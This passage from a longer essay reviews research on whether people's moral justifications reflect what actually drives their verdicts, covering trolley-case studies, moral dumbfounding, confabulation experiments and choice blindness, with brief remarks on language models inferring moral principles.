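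Lawrence Kohlberg, who studied how children's moral thinking develops, and many of his followers classified the justifications people gave for their verdicts and assumed that the principles in those justifications had produced the verdicts. To test that assumption, a researcher must first use controlled cases to establish which features of a case change people's verdicts.

### Three principles and 526 justifications

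Cushman, Young and Hauser, in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, did this in 2006 with 332 visitors to a Harvard website. They tested three principles:

- Action: causing harm by acting is worse than causing equal harm by failing to act.
- Intention: harming someone as a means to a goal is worse than causing equal harm as a side effect.
- Contact: harming someone by touching them is worse than causing equal harm without touching them.

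They used "principle" to mean only an operative factor, one that shifts people's judgments when it varies, whatever the mechanism.

They wrote 18 pairs of cases, six for each principle. In one case, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of a moving boxcar, so that hitting him slows the boxcar and five people survive. Three other cases are each meant to differ from Evan's in one respect. Jeff does not pull a lever that would have kept the man from falling (action). Frank pushes the man off the bridge (contact). Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track and, as a side effect, drops the man in front of it (intention).

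Participants rated each act from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). In 17 of the 18 pairs, the average ratings differed significantly in the direction expected from the principle. In the remaining pair, which tested the contact principle, the difference was in the same direction but could easily have been due to chance. Across the six pairs testing each principle, the average gap was about 0.9 points for action and just under 0.5 for both intention and contact.

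The researchers then put the two cases of a pair side by side, reminded the participant which act they had rated as more permissible, and asked them to justify the difference. They asked about no more than five pairs per person, and only about pairs that the person had rated in line with the principle. After they discarded nonsensical answers and misunderstandings, 526 justifications remained. Two coders, one of them Cushman, marked each justification for five attributes, which could occur together:

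- Sufficient: the person names a factual difference between the cases that accounts for their ratings.
- Failed: the person offers a principle that does not account for their ratings.
- Uncertain: the person says they don't know how to justify the ratings.
- Denial: the person says they now see no moral difference between the cases.
- Alternative explanation: the person adds facts that were not in the cases, or claims to have made a mistake, such as clicking the wrong button.

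| | Action | Contact | Intention | Coders' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 81% | 60% | 32% | 0.77 |
| Failed | 6% | 10% | 16% | 0.32 |
| Uncertain | 5% | 4% | 22% | 0.78 |
| Denial | 2% | 13% | 17% | 0.67 |
| Alternative explanation | 10% | 32% | 29% | 0.69 |

Kappa measures how far two coders agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The coders agreed about failure on 89% of the justifications, which sounds excellent. But failures were rare, and two coders who seldom tick a box will usually agree that it should stay empty. A kappa of 0.32 implies that they would have agreed on about 84% by chance. Cushman and colleagues advise caution about this category, yet they later cite the high rate of failed justifications as evidence against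 Kohlberg's assumption. The figures for sufficient and uncertain justifications are more reliable and support the same conclusion.

A justification counted as sufficient if it cited any difference that fitted the person's ratings, whether or not the researchers were testing it. Even so, 95% of the sufficient justifications relied on the tested principle.

Careless answers could also lower the share of sufficient justifications. Suppose 100 people judge an intention pair, and 20 of them rate the intended harm as worse, 10 rate the side effect as worse and 70 see no difference. If the 10 were slips, probably about 10 of the 20 were too, and those people would have no reason to give for their ratings. Slips matter less when a factor has a strong effect, because they make up a smaller share of the ratings people have to justify. But contact had about as weak an effect as intention, and people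 justified their contact ratings almost twice as often. The gap between the principles also remained when the researchers adjusted for the size of the difference in ratings.

They separately tested claims of having made a mistake. If every alternative explanation were a true report of an error, and errors were equally likely everywhere, such explanations should appear equally often per pair judged. The explanations followed 9% of the intention and contact pairs but only 5% of the action pairs. Cushman and colleagues conclude that some were confabulations, made up because the person had nothing better to say. That is probably right about some of the claims to have clicked the wrong button, but it is less clear for the added facts, since someone reading about Evan may really have doubted that a falling man could slow a boxcar.

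Cushman and colleagues draw a different conclusion about each principle. People may have consciously reasoned from the action principle, since most of them could state it, but they could also have worked it out while comparing the two cases. The intention principle influenced their ratings, but most could not state it, so they probably know it without being able to put it into words. People could often identify the contact principle but were less willing to endorse it. One admitted being fooled because pulling a line seemed more passive than pushing a man. The researchers add that their method is better at showing that people did not reason consciously than at showing that they did.

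Greene and colleagues' later finding about personal force is another reason to be careful with the 60%. Frank both touches the man and uses force, but only the force seems to matter. The explanation "Frank touched him" fits the ratings, and a coder would have marked it as sufficient, but the touch may only have accompanied the force that mattered. When two features occur together, people can mistake one for the other in explaining their own verdicts, just as a model can in explaining Ana's.

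### Double effect on a larger scale

*A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) focused on intention, using answers from about 5,000 visitors to the same website. In its version of the side track dilemma, 89% of those who judged the case first said that Denise, a passenger, may divert the train. In its version of the footbridge dilemma, 11% of those who judged the case first said that a man may push the stranger.

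These two cases differ in many ways, so the researchers also wrote a more closely matched pair. Ned and Oscar each throw a switch that sends a train onto a side track, where it kills one man but slows enough for five others to escape. In Ned's case the man's body slows the train, so his death is the means of saving the five. In Oscar's case a heavy object behind the man slows the train, and his death is a side effect. Among first answers, 56% of people judged Ned's act permissible and 72% judged Oscar's permissible.

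Hauser and colleagues examined 597 justifications from people who permitted Denise's act and condemned the push. They counted a justification as sufficient if it correctly identified any factual difference between the cases, even the sex of the person acting, and gave it as the basis for the verdicts. They set aside 267 people who had left the answer blank or had added assumptions, such as that a man's body cannot stop a train. Of the other 330, 30% gave a sufficient justification. The figure was 41% among those who had read some moral philosophy and 27% among those who had not.

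That 30% depends heavily on the exclusion of 267 people. About 99 people gave sufficient justifications, which is 17% of all 597. If all 267 excluded people had really judged the case on the assumption they mentioned, 61% would have had an adequate explanation. The true figure must be lower, since some of the 267 wrote nothing and others may have invented their assumption afterwards. But a person who believed that the man on the footbridge would not stop the train had a reason to condemn the push, and coders can't tell from the answer whether they held that belief before the verdict.

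Ned and Oscar were harder to study, because only 5.8% of people who saw both cases in one session judged them differently. The researchers therefore recontacted people who had seen one of the cases and had condemned Ned or excused Oscar, and showed them the other case, about 20 weeks later on average. Of the 207 who replied, 33% condemned Ned and excused Oscar. The coders excluded every answer that either of them thought was blank or contained an added assumption. Of the 23 justifications that remained, three were sufficient.

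Hauser and colleagues write that only the principle of double effect can account for the difference between Ned's case and Oscar's. If so, 20 of the 23 people were following a principle they could not state. But Greene and colleagues attribute the difference to the wording, which calls a person a "heavy object" only in Ned's story. The texts also differ in smaller ways, since only Oscar's driver faints and only his train is "rushing" towards the five men. If the wording caused the different verdicts, people who did not mention intention left nothing out of their justifications. Others may have changed their minds about such cases over 20 weeks.

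The researchers chose people whose first answer fitted the principle and contacted them again. Two thirds of those who replied gave both cases the same verdict, so even if double effect explains the 16-point gap between the groups, it doesn't describe most of these people.

### Principles that people use but cannot state

Suppose Carla permits Dennis to pull his lever and forbids Evan to pull his. A model given these verdicts and others like them induces the principle "using someone's death to save others is worse than causing it as a side effect". When a researcher asks Carla for her reason, she says that killing is wrong. Her answer is sincere, but it doesn't explain why she judges the two cases differently, because Dennis kills somebody too. If her verdicts on new pairs of cases keep fitting the induced principle, then the principle correctly identifies what changes her verdicts, and her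 justification is incomplete. A researcher who kept only the principles Carla mentioned would discard the one that best predicts her next verdict.

Cushman and colleagues' figures suggest that testing induced principles against stated ones might work fairly well for the difference between acting and failing to act, which most people mention, and badly for the difference between means and side effects. So if Carla doesn't mention a feature, that is only weak evidence that it plays no part in her verdicts.

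Her silence may still matter to whether the feature is her *reason*. On Davidson's account, it is her reason only if she held it against Evan that he used the man. That is hard to say of the 17% who, on seeing their two answers together, said the cases do not differ morally, unless they changed their minds during the comparison. Anscombe's followers would find it even harder to call intention those people's reason, because those people do not understand their own verdicts in terms of intention.

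But both experiments asked people to explain a difference between two verdicts, an unusual request. Carla judged Evan and Dennis separately, and nobody asked her to compare them until afterwards. She might have no idea what separates the cases and yet, if asked about Evan alone, say at once, "He threw that man away like a sandbag," which would be a good description of harming someone as a means. Hauser and colleagues classed an answer as insufficient if it explained one verdict by the five lives saved and the other by the wrongness of killing without resolving the conflict between them. Such an answer doesn't explain the pattern, but it could accurately describe what the person had in mind each time.

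A fairer test of Carla's knowledge would ask about one case at a time and record whether she mentions the feature unprompted. With this test, researchers would probably credit more people with the intention principle. They would also find people who mention the five lives in one case and the killing in another because each was the most vivid part of the story.

### The same verdict on different grounds

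People can agree on a verdict and still disagree about the reasons for it. In Machidon and colleagues' study of 500 test items, three of five annotators judged each item and gave reasons for their verdicts. Pairs of annotators agreed on the verdict 88.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.755.

For the everyday wrongs, an annotator who condemned the act picked one or more grounds from a list of ten, which goes back to the British philosopher W. D. Ross and includes harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping, gratitude and respectfulness. To compare two annotators' choices, Machidon and colleagues used the Jaccard index, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of different items they contain altogether:

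J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

If one annotator picks harm and promise-keeping and another picks harm and respectfulness, they share one of the three grounds chosen, so the index is 0.33. Identical choices score 1 and choices with nothing in common score 0.

The average was 0.42 for everyday wrongs but only 0.265 for duty cases, in which somebody offers an excuse for not doing what they should. Annotators could choose from the same list in duty cases if they saw the case in moral terms.

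Part of the gap between the 88% agreement on verdicts and the 0.42 overlap in grounds is due to chance, because two people are more likely to match by luck on a yes-or-no verdict than on a choice from ten grounds. Harm made up 41.3% of the grounds people chose for everyday wrongs, and respectfulness 18.4%. If two annotators ignored the stories and each picked one ground at random, in the proportions people chose them, their average overlap would be at least 0.22. So an overlap of 0.42 reflects some real agreement, though much less than on the verdicts.

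Some of the rest may come from differences in vocabulary. If a man lies to his sister about a loan, one annotator may call it a failure of truthfulness and another a broken promise, though both are thinking of the same lie. Machidon and colleagues also point out an act can be wrong on several grounds at once, so low overlap doesn't necessarily mean anyone made a mistake. But if people who agree on a verdict object to different things, a principle induced from the majority's verdicts can't be the reason everyone in the majority had.

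Machidon and colleagues call these choices *expressed* grounds and say they are not evidence of what caused the judgments. An annotator who ticks "harm" is reporting what they think is wrong with the act, or at least which item on the list seemed to fit. We would need a test like Ana's forty stories to learn whether harm changed the verdict. The five annotators also had a broadly Central European background, so other groups might choose differently.

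The researchers gave the same task to language models. The leading models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, matched the human majority's verdicts on 88% to 89% of items, but their grounds overlapped less with people's. Across all seven models, the overlap between a model's grounds and a person's was 0.35 for everyday wrongs and 0.235 for duty cases, which isn't much below the overlap between two people. But the models differed from people systematically. Respectfulness made up 25.7% of the leading models' grounds, and people chose promise-keeping and truthfulness more often than the models did.

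In one of the duty cases, a driver who should pay cash at a toll booth says he doesn't have to because he stole the car. All three annotators and all the models rejected this excuse, but two of the annotators marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model marked it as morally wrong. The models were giving reasons for their own verdicts, not guessing the annotators' reasons. But if they lean the same way when they propose principles, they could easily induce "stealing is wrong" from people's rejection of the excuse, and miss that two of the three annotators found it irrelevant.

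### People who seem to have no reason

*Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000) makes the more radical claim that people can be dumbfounded, meaning that they stubbornly keep a moral verdict, with some puzzlement, though they have no reasons to support it. The best-known story is about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, decide not to do it again and keep it secret, which makes them feel closer. The researchers wrote the story to be harmless, so that people could not condemn the act by pointing to harm. In another story, a woman eats part of a donated corpse.

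An interviewer asked students whether what Julie and Mark did was wrong and why, then argued against whatever they said. If they mentioned harm, the interviewer reminded them that nobody had been harmed. The share of students who thought it was all right rose from 20% at first to 32% by the end. Many ran out of arguments and said that they just knew it was wrong. Jonathan Haidt concluded that a flash of revulsion produces the verdict and that people look for reasons afterwards.

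If Haidt is right, a model that induces "sex between siblings causes harm" from such verdicts would be describing a reason that did not produce them, and "disgusting acts are wrong" would be closer to the cause. But Cushman and colleagues note that Haidt had not shown that the verdicts required any principle more complicated than "sex between siblings is wrong". The students could easily state that principle but could not justify it. Most people would also get stuck if an interviewer kept asking why causing pain is wrong, but nobody would conclude that they condemned a torturer for no reason.

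In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) doubted that readers accept the assurances in the story. They asked 24 students to rate how believable each assurance was, from 0 to 100. The average was 83 for keeping the secret, but 37 for never doing it again, 25 for no damage to the relationship and 20 for no bad consequences at all. Every student rated at least one of the four assurances 40 or less.

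In a second study, they repeated the interview with 28 students, 21 of whom condemned the act. Students could choose from a list of reasons, such as that it would harm the siblings emotionally or that it *could* have harmed them, and could add their own. The interviewer then argued that no harm had occurred or would occur. None of the 19 who heard the argument changed their verdict, but the number of reasons per student fell from about two to 0.28. Fifteen of the 21 at some point chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. They looked as dumbfounded as Haidt's students, but when asked afterwards, all 21 still didn't believe that the act would have no bad consequences.

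The argument had not refuted some of the reasons they gave up. An act could have caused harm even if it caused none. Drunk driving, for example, is wrong even if the driver gets home safely. Most of the students the researchers then questioned about the inconsistency said they had felt under pressure, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible. A researcher who interviewed Ana in this way could record that she had no reason for her verdict when she had one but had stopped giving it.

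In their third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who truly had no reasons for their verdicts. Such a person had to believe both that the act was harmless and that harmless breaches of moral norms are acceptable. Of 53 students, 14 met both conditions, of whom only four had condemned the act. One of the four said he had only been reporting the prevailing norm. When an interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to the other three, one changed her verdict, another gave up the view that harmless breaches are acceptable, and the third kept his verdict without resolving the conflict. Royzman and colleagues put the rate of dumbfounding at one in 53.

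That figure shows how rarely people condemn an act with no available reason. It is much weaker evidence of why the other students condemned it. Someone can have a reason and judge on a different basis, just as Davidson's poisoner had a merciful reason but may not have acted on it. The students rated the assurances four weeks after giving their verdicts, and Royzman and colleagues allow that people may infer harm from having already decided that an act is wrong. Doubts about the relationship predicted condemnation better than disgust did, but this was a correlation in a small group.

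Another team of psychologists tested the drunk-driving point directly, with Julie and Mark rewritten as first cousins. People who thought the act more likely to have caused harm also thought it more wrong. One group then read three ways things could have gone badly, such as failed contraception, and another read three neutral ways the trip could have been different, such as going to Switzerland. On a seven-point scale, the first group rated the act 5.04 for wrongness and the second 4.57. The results for the story about eating human flesh were similar. The experiment shows that considering risk can make people's verdicts harsher, though the effect is modest. It does not show that risk moved Haidt's students, because a reminder of risk might give people a reason they had not thought of.

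Later replications suggest that dumbfounding exists but is less common than Haidt's interviews implied. Nobody had published the original study in a peer-reviewed journal or repeated it directly when McHugh, McGann and colleagues tested for dumbfounding in *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017). In two of their studies, they counted 20% and 16% of participants as dumbfounded, or 32% and 24% if they included people who offered only a declaration such as "It's just wrong". The rate also depended on whether people talked to an interviewer or answered on a computer.

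Much of the remaining dispute is about those bare declarations. Royzman and colleagues found that students who made them were more likely to hold that breaking a moral norm is wrong in itself. For these students, "It's just wrong" may be a badly phrased statement of a rule. A model that induces "sex between siblings is always wrong" from their verdicts might then capture their actual reason for condemning Julie and Mark, even though an interviewer would have classified them as having no reason.

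Other people may find it hard to put a reason into words at that moment. *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2023) tested the prediction that people with less attention to spare would give fewer reasons for a verdict, and reported that this can happen. If so, a missing justification may only reflect how hard it was to produce one. Most of the evidence about dumbfounding comes from Western participants, though *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the research to non-Western samples.

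How well people can justify a verdict also depends on what an interviewer asks them to justify. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people more often ran out of reasons when justifying their condemnation of a harmless but offensive act than when justifying their view of the person who did it. Someone who can't say what was wrong with eating part of a corpse may find it easy to say what sort of person would do it. Principles of the form "doing X is wrong" leave out such judgments of character. If Ana had ticked "wrong" because she distrusted the person, a model could reproduce her verdicts with a rule about acts, but she would struggle to defend that rule because it wasn't quite what she meant.

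### How asking for reasons changes verdicts

Asking people for their reasons can change the verdicts those reasons are supposed to explain, so a researcher can't simply collect both. In Haidt's interviews, the share of students who accepted what Julie and Mark did rose by 12 percentage points. In Royzman and colleagues' third study, the two students who resolved the inconsistency each gave up something they had said earlier, and one of them gave up her verdict. Some of Cushman and colleagues' participants disowned a difference they had made in their own ratings.

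In these examples an interviewer argued with people or confronted them with their answers, but simply asking people to think about their reasons can also have an effect. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes three experiments by Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Bertram Gawronski, with 165, 249 and 503 participants. Everyone judged the same 48 dilemmas, but one group was told to think about reasons for their answers and another to rely on their intuitions. The researchers analysed the answers with Gawronski's model, which separates the influence of outcomes (*C*), norms (*N*) and a preference for doing nothing (*I*).

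In all three experiments, people who thought about reasons followed moral norms more, being more likely to oppose acts that cause harm and to support acts that prevent it. Their concern for outcomes increased in only one experiment, and the effect on their preference for doing nothing was inconsistent. The time people spent on their answers did not explain the increase in following norms. In the third experiment, another group thought carefully about their intuitions and did not show the same increase, so the effect seems to come from looking for reasons rather than from thinking harder in general.

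Suppose that asking for reasons raises somebody's *N* from 0.5 to 0.6 while *C* stays at 0.2 and *I* at 0.5. In a standard sacrificial dilemma, the chance that she acts falls from

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 40%

to 36%. When a sacrifice is already under way and she can stop it, her chance of acting rises from 60% to 64%. No single answer would give this away. Over many dilemmas, a method that induces principles from her verdicts would give the norm against killing more weight than it had before anyone asked her to explain herself.

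The instruction to rely on intuition may itself have made people follow norms less than they otherwise would have. Kara-Yakoubian describes no group that judged the dilemmas without instructions on how to decide, so the experiments don't show which set of verdicts is closer to what people would say on their own. The researchers also didn't control which reasons people thought about.

The effect complicates data sets that record a verdict and its grounds together, as Machidon and colleagues' does. Someone who knows she will have to tick a principle may look for one before she answers. Her verdict and the principle she ticks will then agree more closely than they otherwise would, which will look like evidence that the principle was her reason. In a sense it may have been her reason for that verdict, but it would be risky to assume that the same principle explains verdicts she gives quickly,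 when nobody asks why.

A researcher could have Ana judge all forty stories before mentioning reasons, then ask about a few of them one at a time, and only later show her pairs on which her verdicts differ. To check whether the questions changed how she judges, the researcher could then give her new stories and see whether promises count for more than before. But by the time Ana explains her first verdict, she has read all forty stories. If she has forgotten what she was thinking, she may answer by rereading the story and working out what she must have minded.

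## Evidence that people invent reasons after the fact

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people piece together their reasons after the fact, even when asked seconds after a judgment. In their view, a person reporting what influenced her picks something that was present and would plausibly lead anyone to judge that way. She doesn't recall how she made the judgment, though it feels to her like looking inward.

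Nisbett and Wilson thought that people learn many of their ideas about plausible causes from their culture. They suspected that a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests has asked himself why people enjoy parties, and then checked only that nobody he strongly disliked was there.

Under this theory, many reports can still be correct. Someone who is hit by a stranger will dislike him and say accurately why, because the blow was easy to notice and is an obvious reason for dislike. Reports should be accurate when the real influence is easy to notice and plausible, and when few other plausible influences are present. Ana's six promise stories don't meet the last condition, since the victims' tears are also easy to notice and a plausible reason to condemn someone.

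### Shoppers, readers and a job applicant

In the best-known study, Nisbett and Wilson invited 52 passers-by to take part in what looked like a consumer survey. They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone said it had not.

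People also credited influences that had no detectable effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the passage, but 86% of those who had read the description thought it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted that it would have increased the impact for them too. Readers of moral vignettes could similarly credit a vivid detail that had no effect on their verdicts.

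In another experiment, students watched an interview with a college teacher who spoke with a European accent. Half saw him act warm and enthusiastic, and half saw him act rigid and distrustful. Most of the first group found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, and most of the second found them irritating, though they were essentially the same in both films. The second group denied that disliking the teacher had affected their view of his accent, and claimed that the accent had made them dislike him. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that these students had reversed cause and effect. That goes a little too far, because an accent that has begun to irritate you may lower your opinion of the speaker further, but the students had missed the main influence. Ruth could make the same mistake with Tom if her dislike of him makes his lateness look worse and she then gives the lateness as her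 only reason.

The most direct test of the theory was an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor and judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was. The researchers varied five features of the file independently, including whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had an excellent academic record and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, so they could measure how each feature affected the judgments. They also asked the readers how each feature had affected their judgments, and asked observers who had not seen the file to guess how such features would affect judgments.

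| Judgment of the applicant | Correlation between readers' reports and observers' guesses | Correlation between readers' reports and real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Likeable | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathetic | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexible | 0.77 | 0.11 |

People generally know that a good academic record makes a person seem intelligent, so readers and observers were both right about what influenced that judgment. Both were wrong in similar ways about the other three judgments. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

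The mistakes that readers and observers share are better evidence of invented reasons than the answers both get right, because a reader might know from experience what an observer guesses from common sense. If readers were remembering their own thoughts, it is hard to see why they would misremember them in the way that strangers expect. However, each correlation compares averages for only five features, so a correlation of 0.11 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.86 and 0.90. The table therefore cannot show that readers knew nothing about the other three judgments.

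Nisbett and Wilson also had to explain some evidence against their view. Other researchers had fitted equations like Hoffman's to the judgments of clinicians and stockbrokers, then asked them how much weight they had given each piece of information. The reported weights differed substantially from the fitted ones but corresponded to some extent in almost every study. Nisbett and Wilson replied that experts learn in training how much each piece of information should count, and could have given the same answer before seeing any patients. They proposed also asking each expert what weights a colleague would use, to see whether the weights he reported for himself predicted his judgments any better than the weights he gave for the colleague.

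Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong about what influenced them, though they were no better than their participants at predicting what would influence whom. They also acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied that an item's position affected their choice to avoid looking foolish. And the studies could not show that people would still be wrong if interrupted in the middle of a judgment and asked to pay attention to it.

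### Were the shoppers wrong about their reasons?

In their 2014 review *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks object that the shoppers probably did not choose by position. They take the argument from a 1978 reply by Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller. Suppose a shopper examines the stockings from left to right, compares each pair with the one before, and switches to the new pair if it seems no worse. Because the stockings are identical, she will end up with the right-most pair. She judged by quality throughout, and position affected her choice only because it determined which pair she examined last. Similarly, they argue, if someone views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one, nobody would think the day of the week had unconsciously influenced him.

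Nisbett and Wilson didn't ask the shoppers whether they had compared the pairs in this way, so the rule is only a possible explanation. It can't explain every choice, because some people chose the left-most pair, which no one following the rule would choose. And a shopper who praised the knit of the fourth pair was still describing an advantage it didn't have.

The philosopher Constantine Sandis thinks the shopper may nevertheless have given her reason correctly. In *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, Sandis (2015) distinguishes the considerations on which a person acts from the facts that explain why those considerations appealed to her. His example is a Professor Moody, whose moods affect his grading without his knowledge. In a bad mood, he finds a reference in an essay pedestrian that he would have found imaginative in a good mood. His mood explains the grade, but it was not a consideration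 on which he acted. Similarly, the position of the stockings may explain why one pair seemed better, while the shopper chose it for its supposed quality. Philosophers call the position an explanatory reason and the quality a motivating one.

A shopper who says she preferred a pair of stockings for its finer knit gives her actual reason only if the pair seemed better to her before anyone asked why. *Confabulation and rational obligations for self knowledge* argues that the shoppers generally perceived no reason for their preference, since all the stockings were the same. Sandis discusses a marketing study in which women used the same detergent from three differently coloured boxes for a few weeks and complained that the one from the yellow box was too strong. They had weeks to form that impression before they reported it. The shoppers had to name a best pair on the spot, so some may have noticed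 a finer knit only when they needed a reason to give.

In *Degraded conditions*, Antony (2014) grants that people confabulate when they had no reason for a decision, but denies that this discredits introspection in general. Ana is in a better position than the shoppers because her stories do contain things that count against the agents. Her problem is that she has two good candidates for her reason, whereas the stockings gave the shoppers none.

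*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) reinterprets the same experiment and argues that the sceptical interpretation contains two confusions. First, sceptics test whether people know the psychological causes of a decision process, but the proper object of introspection is the process itself. Second, they treat reasoning about a past decision, or looking back on it, as introspection. Suppose that Ana cares about promises because her father broke so many. She might not be able to discover this by introspection, but her ignorance of it would not make her wrong about what she held against the six agents. This reply is less helpful to anyone who has only Ana's explanation, because she is already looking back on her decision when a researcher asks about it.

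Other critics questioned the methods. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, called the review of earlier research selective and argued that participants may have answered as the experimenters seemed to want. The psychologist Peter White hypothesised that people's reports are more accurate when they remember the events in question, but *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) found no support for this in his data or in a new experiment with 51 students. White later concluded that tests had not settled whether people do better than observers. Newell and Shanks think the later research clearly shows that people do better.

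### Swapped faces and reversed answers

A group at Lund University in Sweden avoided the dispute about observers by asking people to explain choices they had not made. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) summarises the original face study, published in 2005. Participants looked at pairs of photographs of women and chose the more attractive face. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. The researchers called this failure to notice choice blindness.

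When participants missed the swap, they usually explained the choice without difficulty, praising the eyes or the mouth of the woman they had rejected. Independent raters found no difference in specificity, emotion or certainty between these explanations and explanations of real choices, although the researchers had expected the explanations of swapped choices to be vaguer, less emotional and less certain. In a second study with 80 people, Johansson and colleagues compared the words in 163 explanations of swapped choices with those in 228 explanations of real ones and found very few differences.

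The wording alone may not show that people make up both kinds of explanation in the same way. "She has nice eyes" is easy to invent, but it may also be a perfectly good reason for choosing a face, so the same words could be an invented explanation or a true one.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, extended the trick to moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 statements, from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Of these people, 81 rated general principles, such as whether an act that might harm the innocent can still be permissible, and 79 rated current issues in Sweden, such as whether the government should monitor email to fight terrorism. Some of the statements were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When a participant folded the first page over the back of the clipboard, the slip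 stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off, leaving the opposite statements beside the same ratings. Somebody who had strongly agreed that email surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted.

The interviewers reversed two of each person's answers, then asked the person to read aloud and explain three answers, including those two. The analysis covered 271 reversals. It excluded 36 reversals of neutral ratings, which changed nothing, and 13 in which the trick failed.

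| | Noticed at once | Claimed afterwards to have noticed | Total noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General principles | 33.8% | 10.6% | 44.4% |
| Current issues | 48.6% | 1.4% | 50.0% |

So people noticed roughly half of the reversals, about twice the rate for the faces. Hall and colleagues report that 69% of participants missed at least one. That is higher than the miss rate implied by the table because each person had two chances to miss a reversal. If everyone had two usable reversals, about 31% of participants caught both, 32% caught one and 37% caught neither.

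Some of the opinions that people failed to defend were far from neutral. On the reversals they missed, the average rating was 2.8 or 7.2, depending on the direction, so the trick moved their answers 4.4 points along the scale. People noticed more often when they had given more extreme ratings, but they still missed 31.4% of the reversals of ratings of 1 or 9. Those who described their moral opinions as strong were no more likely to notice than anyone else.

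Three raters then read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers. In at least one explanation, 53% of the participants argued for the opposite of their original opinion so clearly that all three raters agreed on it.

An argument for permitting surveillance cannot be a person's reason for answering that it should be forbidden. The study therefore shows that people can sincerely give a fluent justification without consulting whatever produced their answer. An interviewer can't tell from a justification's fluency whether it is true.

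The study does not show that people had no reasons for their original answers. Suppose Nils wants surveillance forbidden because he cares about privacy, but also thinks it might prevent an attack. If he defends the reversed answer by talking about preventing attacks, he is giving a consideration he already had in mind but had given less weight than privacy. Or the reversed page may have changed his mind without his noticing, in which case his argument gives his actual reason for the new opinion, though not for the old one. The interviewer also summed up each answer with a question like "so you do agree that surveillance ought to be permitted?", which may have made the answer seem settled.

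The experiment by Hall and colleagues also doesn't show how often people invent reasons for answers that nobody has tampered with. A person who trusts a false record of her opinion is misled about what she thought, but with a correct record she might remember why she thought it. Hall and colleagues point out that their result is also a problem for Haidt's view that a gut feeling comes first and the reasons follow, which he supported with his interviews on moral dumbfounding. If people had strong gut feelings about these issues, the reversed answers should have felt wrong to more of them.

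Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, tried a similar trick in Argentina before the 2015 presidential election. The 56 people interviewed face to face missed 60% of the reversals of their answers, and people in an online version missed 55% of 4,848 reversals. The researchers also told participants that their answers, some of them reversed, placed them closer to the candidate they opposed. None of the 56 changed their voting intention. Online, 5% changed it, compared with 3.9% of a group whose answers were unaltered, a difference that could easily be chance. An earlier Swedish study had found that such feedback could change voting intentions, so whether these tricks affect people's wider commitments seems to depend on the setting.

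The online participants were less confident in reversed answers than in real ones, even when they didn't ask to change them. Rieznik and colleagues call this unconscious detection, but there may be a simpler explanation. The program moved every reversed answer to just past the middle of the scale, and people may feel less sure of a mild opinion than of a strong one.

### A disgusting word

In 2005, the psychologists Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt used hypnosis to influence people's moral verdicts with something that could not be a reason for them. They hypnotised people who respond strongly to hypnosis and told them they would feel a flash of disgust whenever they read a particular word, "take" for some and "often" for others. The participants then judged vignettes about wrongs such as bribery, and condemned the acts more severely when the text contained their word.

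Wheatley and Haidt also included a story in which nobody does anything wrong. Dan, a student council representative, picks discussion topics that will interest both professors and students. Some people whose version contained the word they had been hypnotized to find disgusting condemned him anyway, and a few justified this by suggesting that he was up to something or only wanted to be popular. This is a clearer case of invented moral reasons than the reversed survey, because the story gives no grounds for suspecting Dan. On Sandis's account, though, disgust may have made Dan *seem* shifty, and the participants then condemned him for that. Their explanations would accurately describe what they held against him but leave out why they saw him that way.

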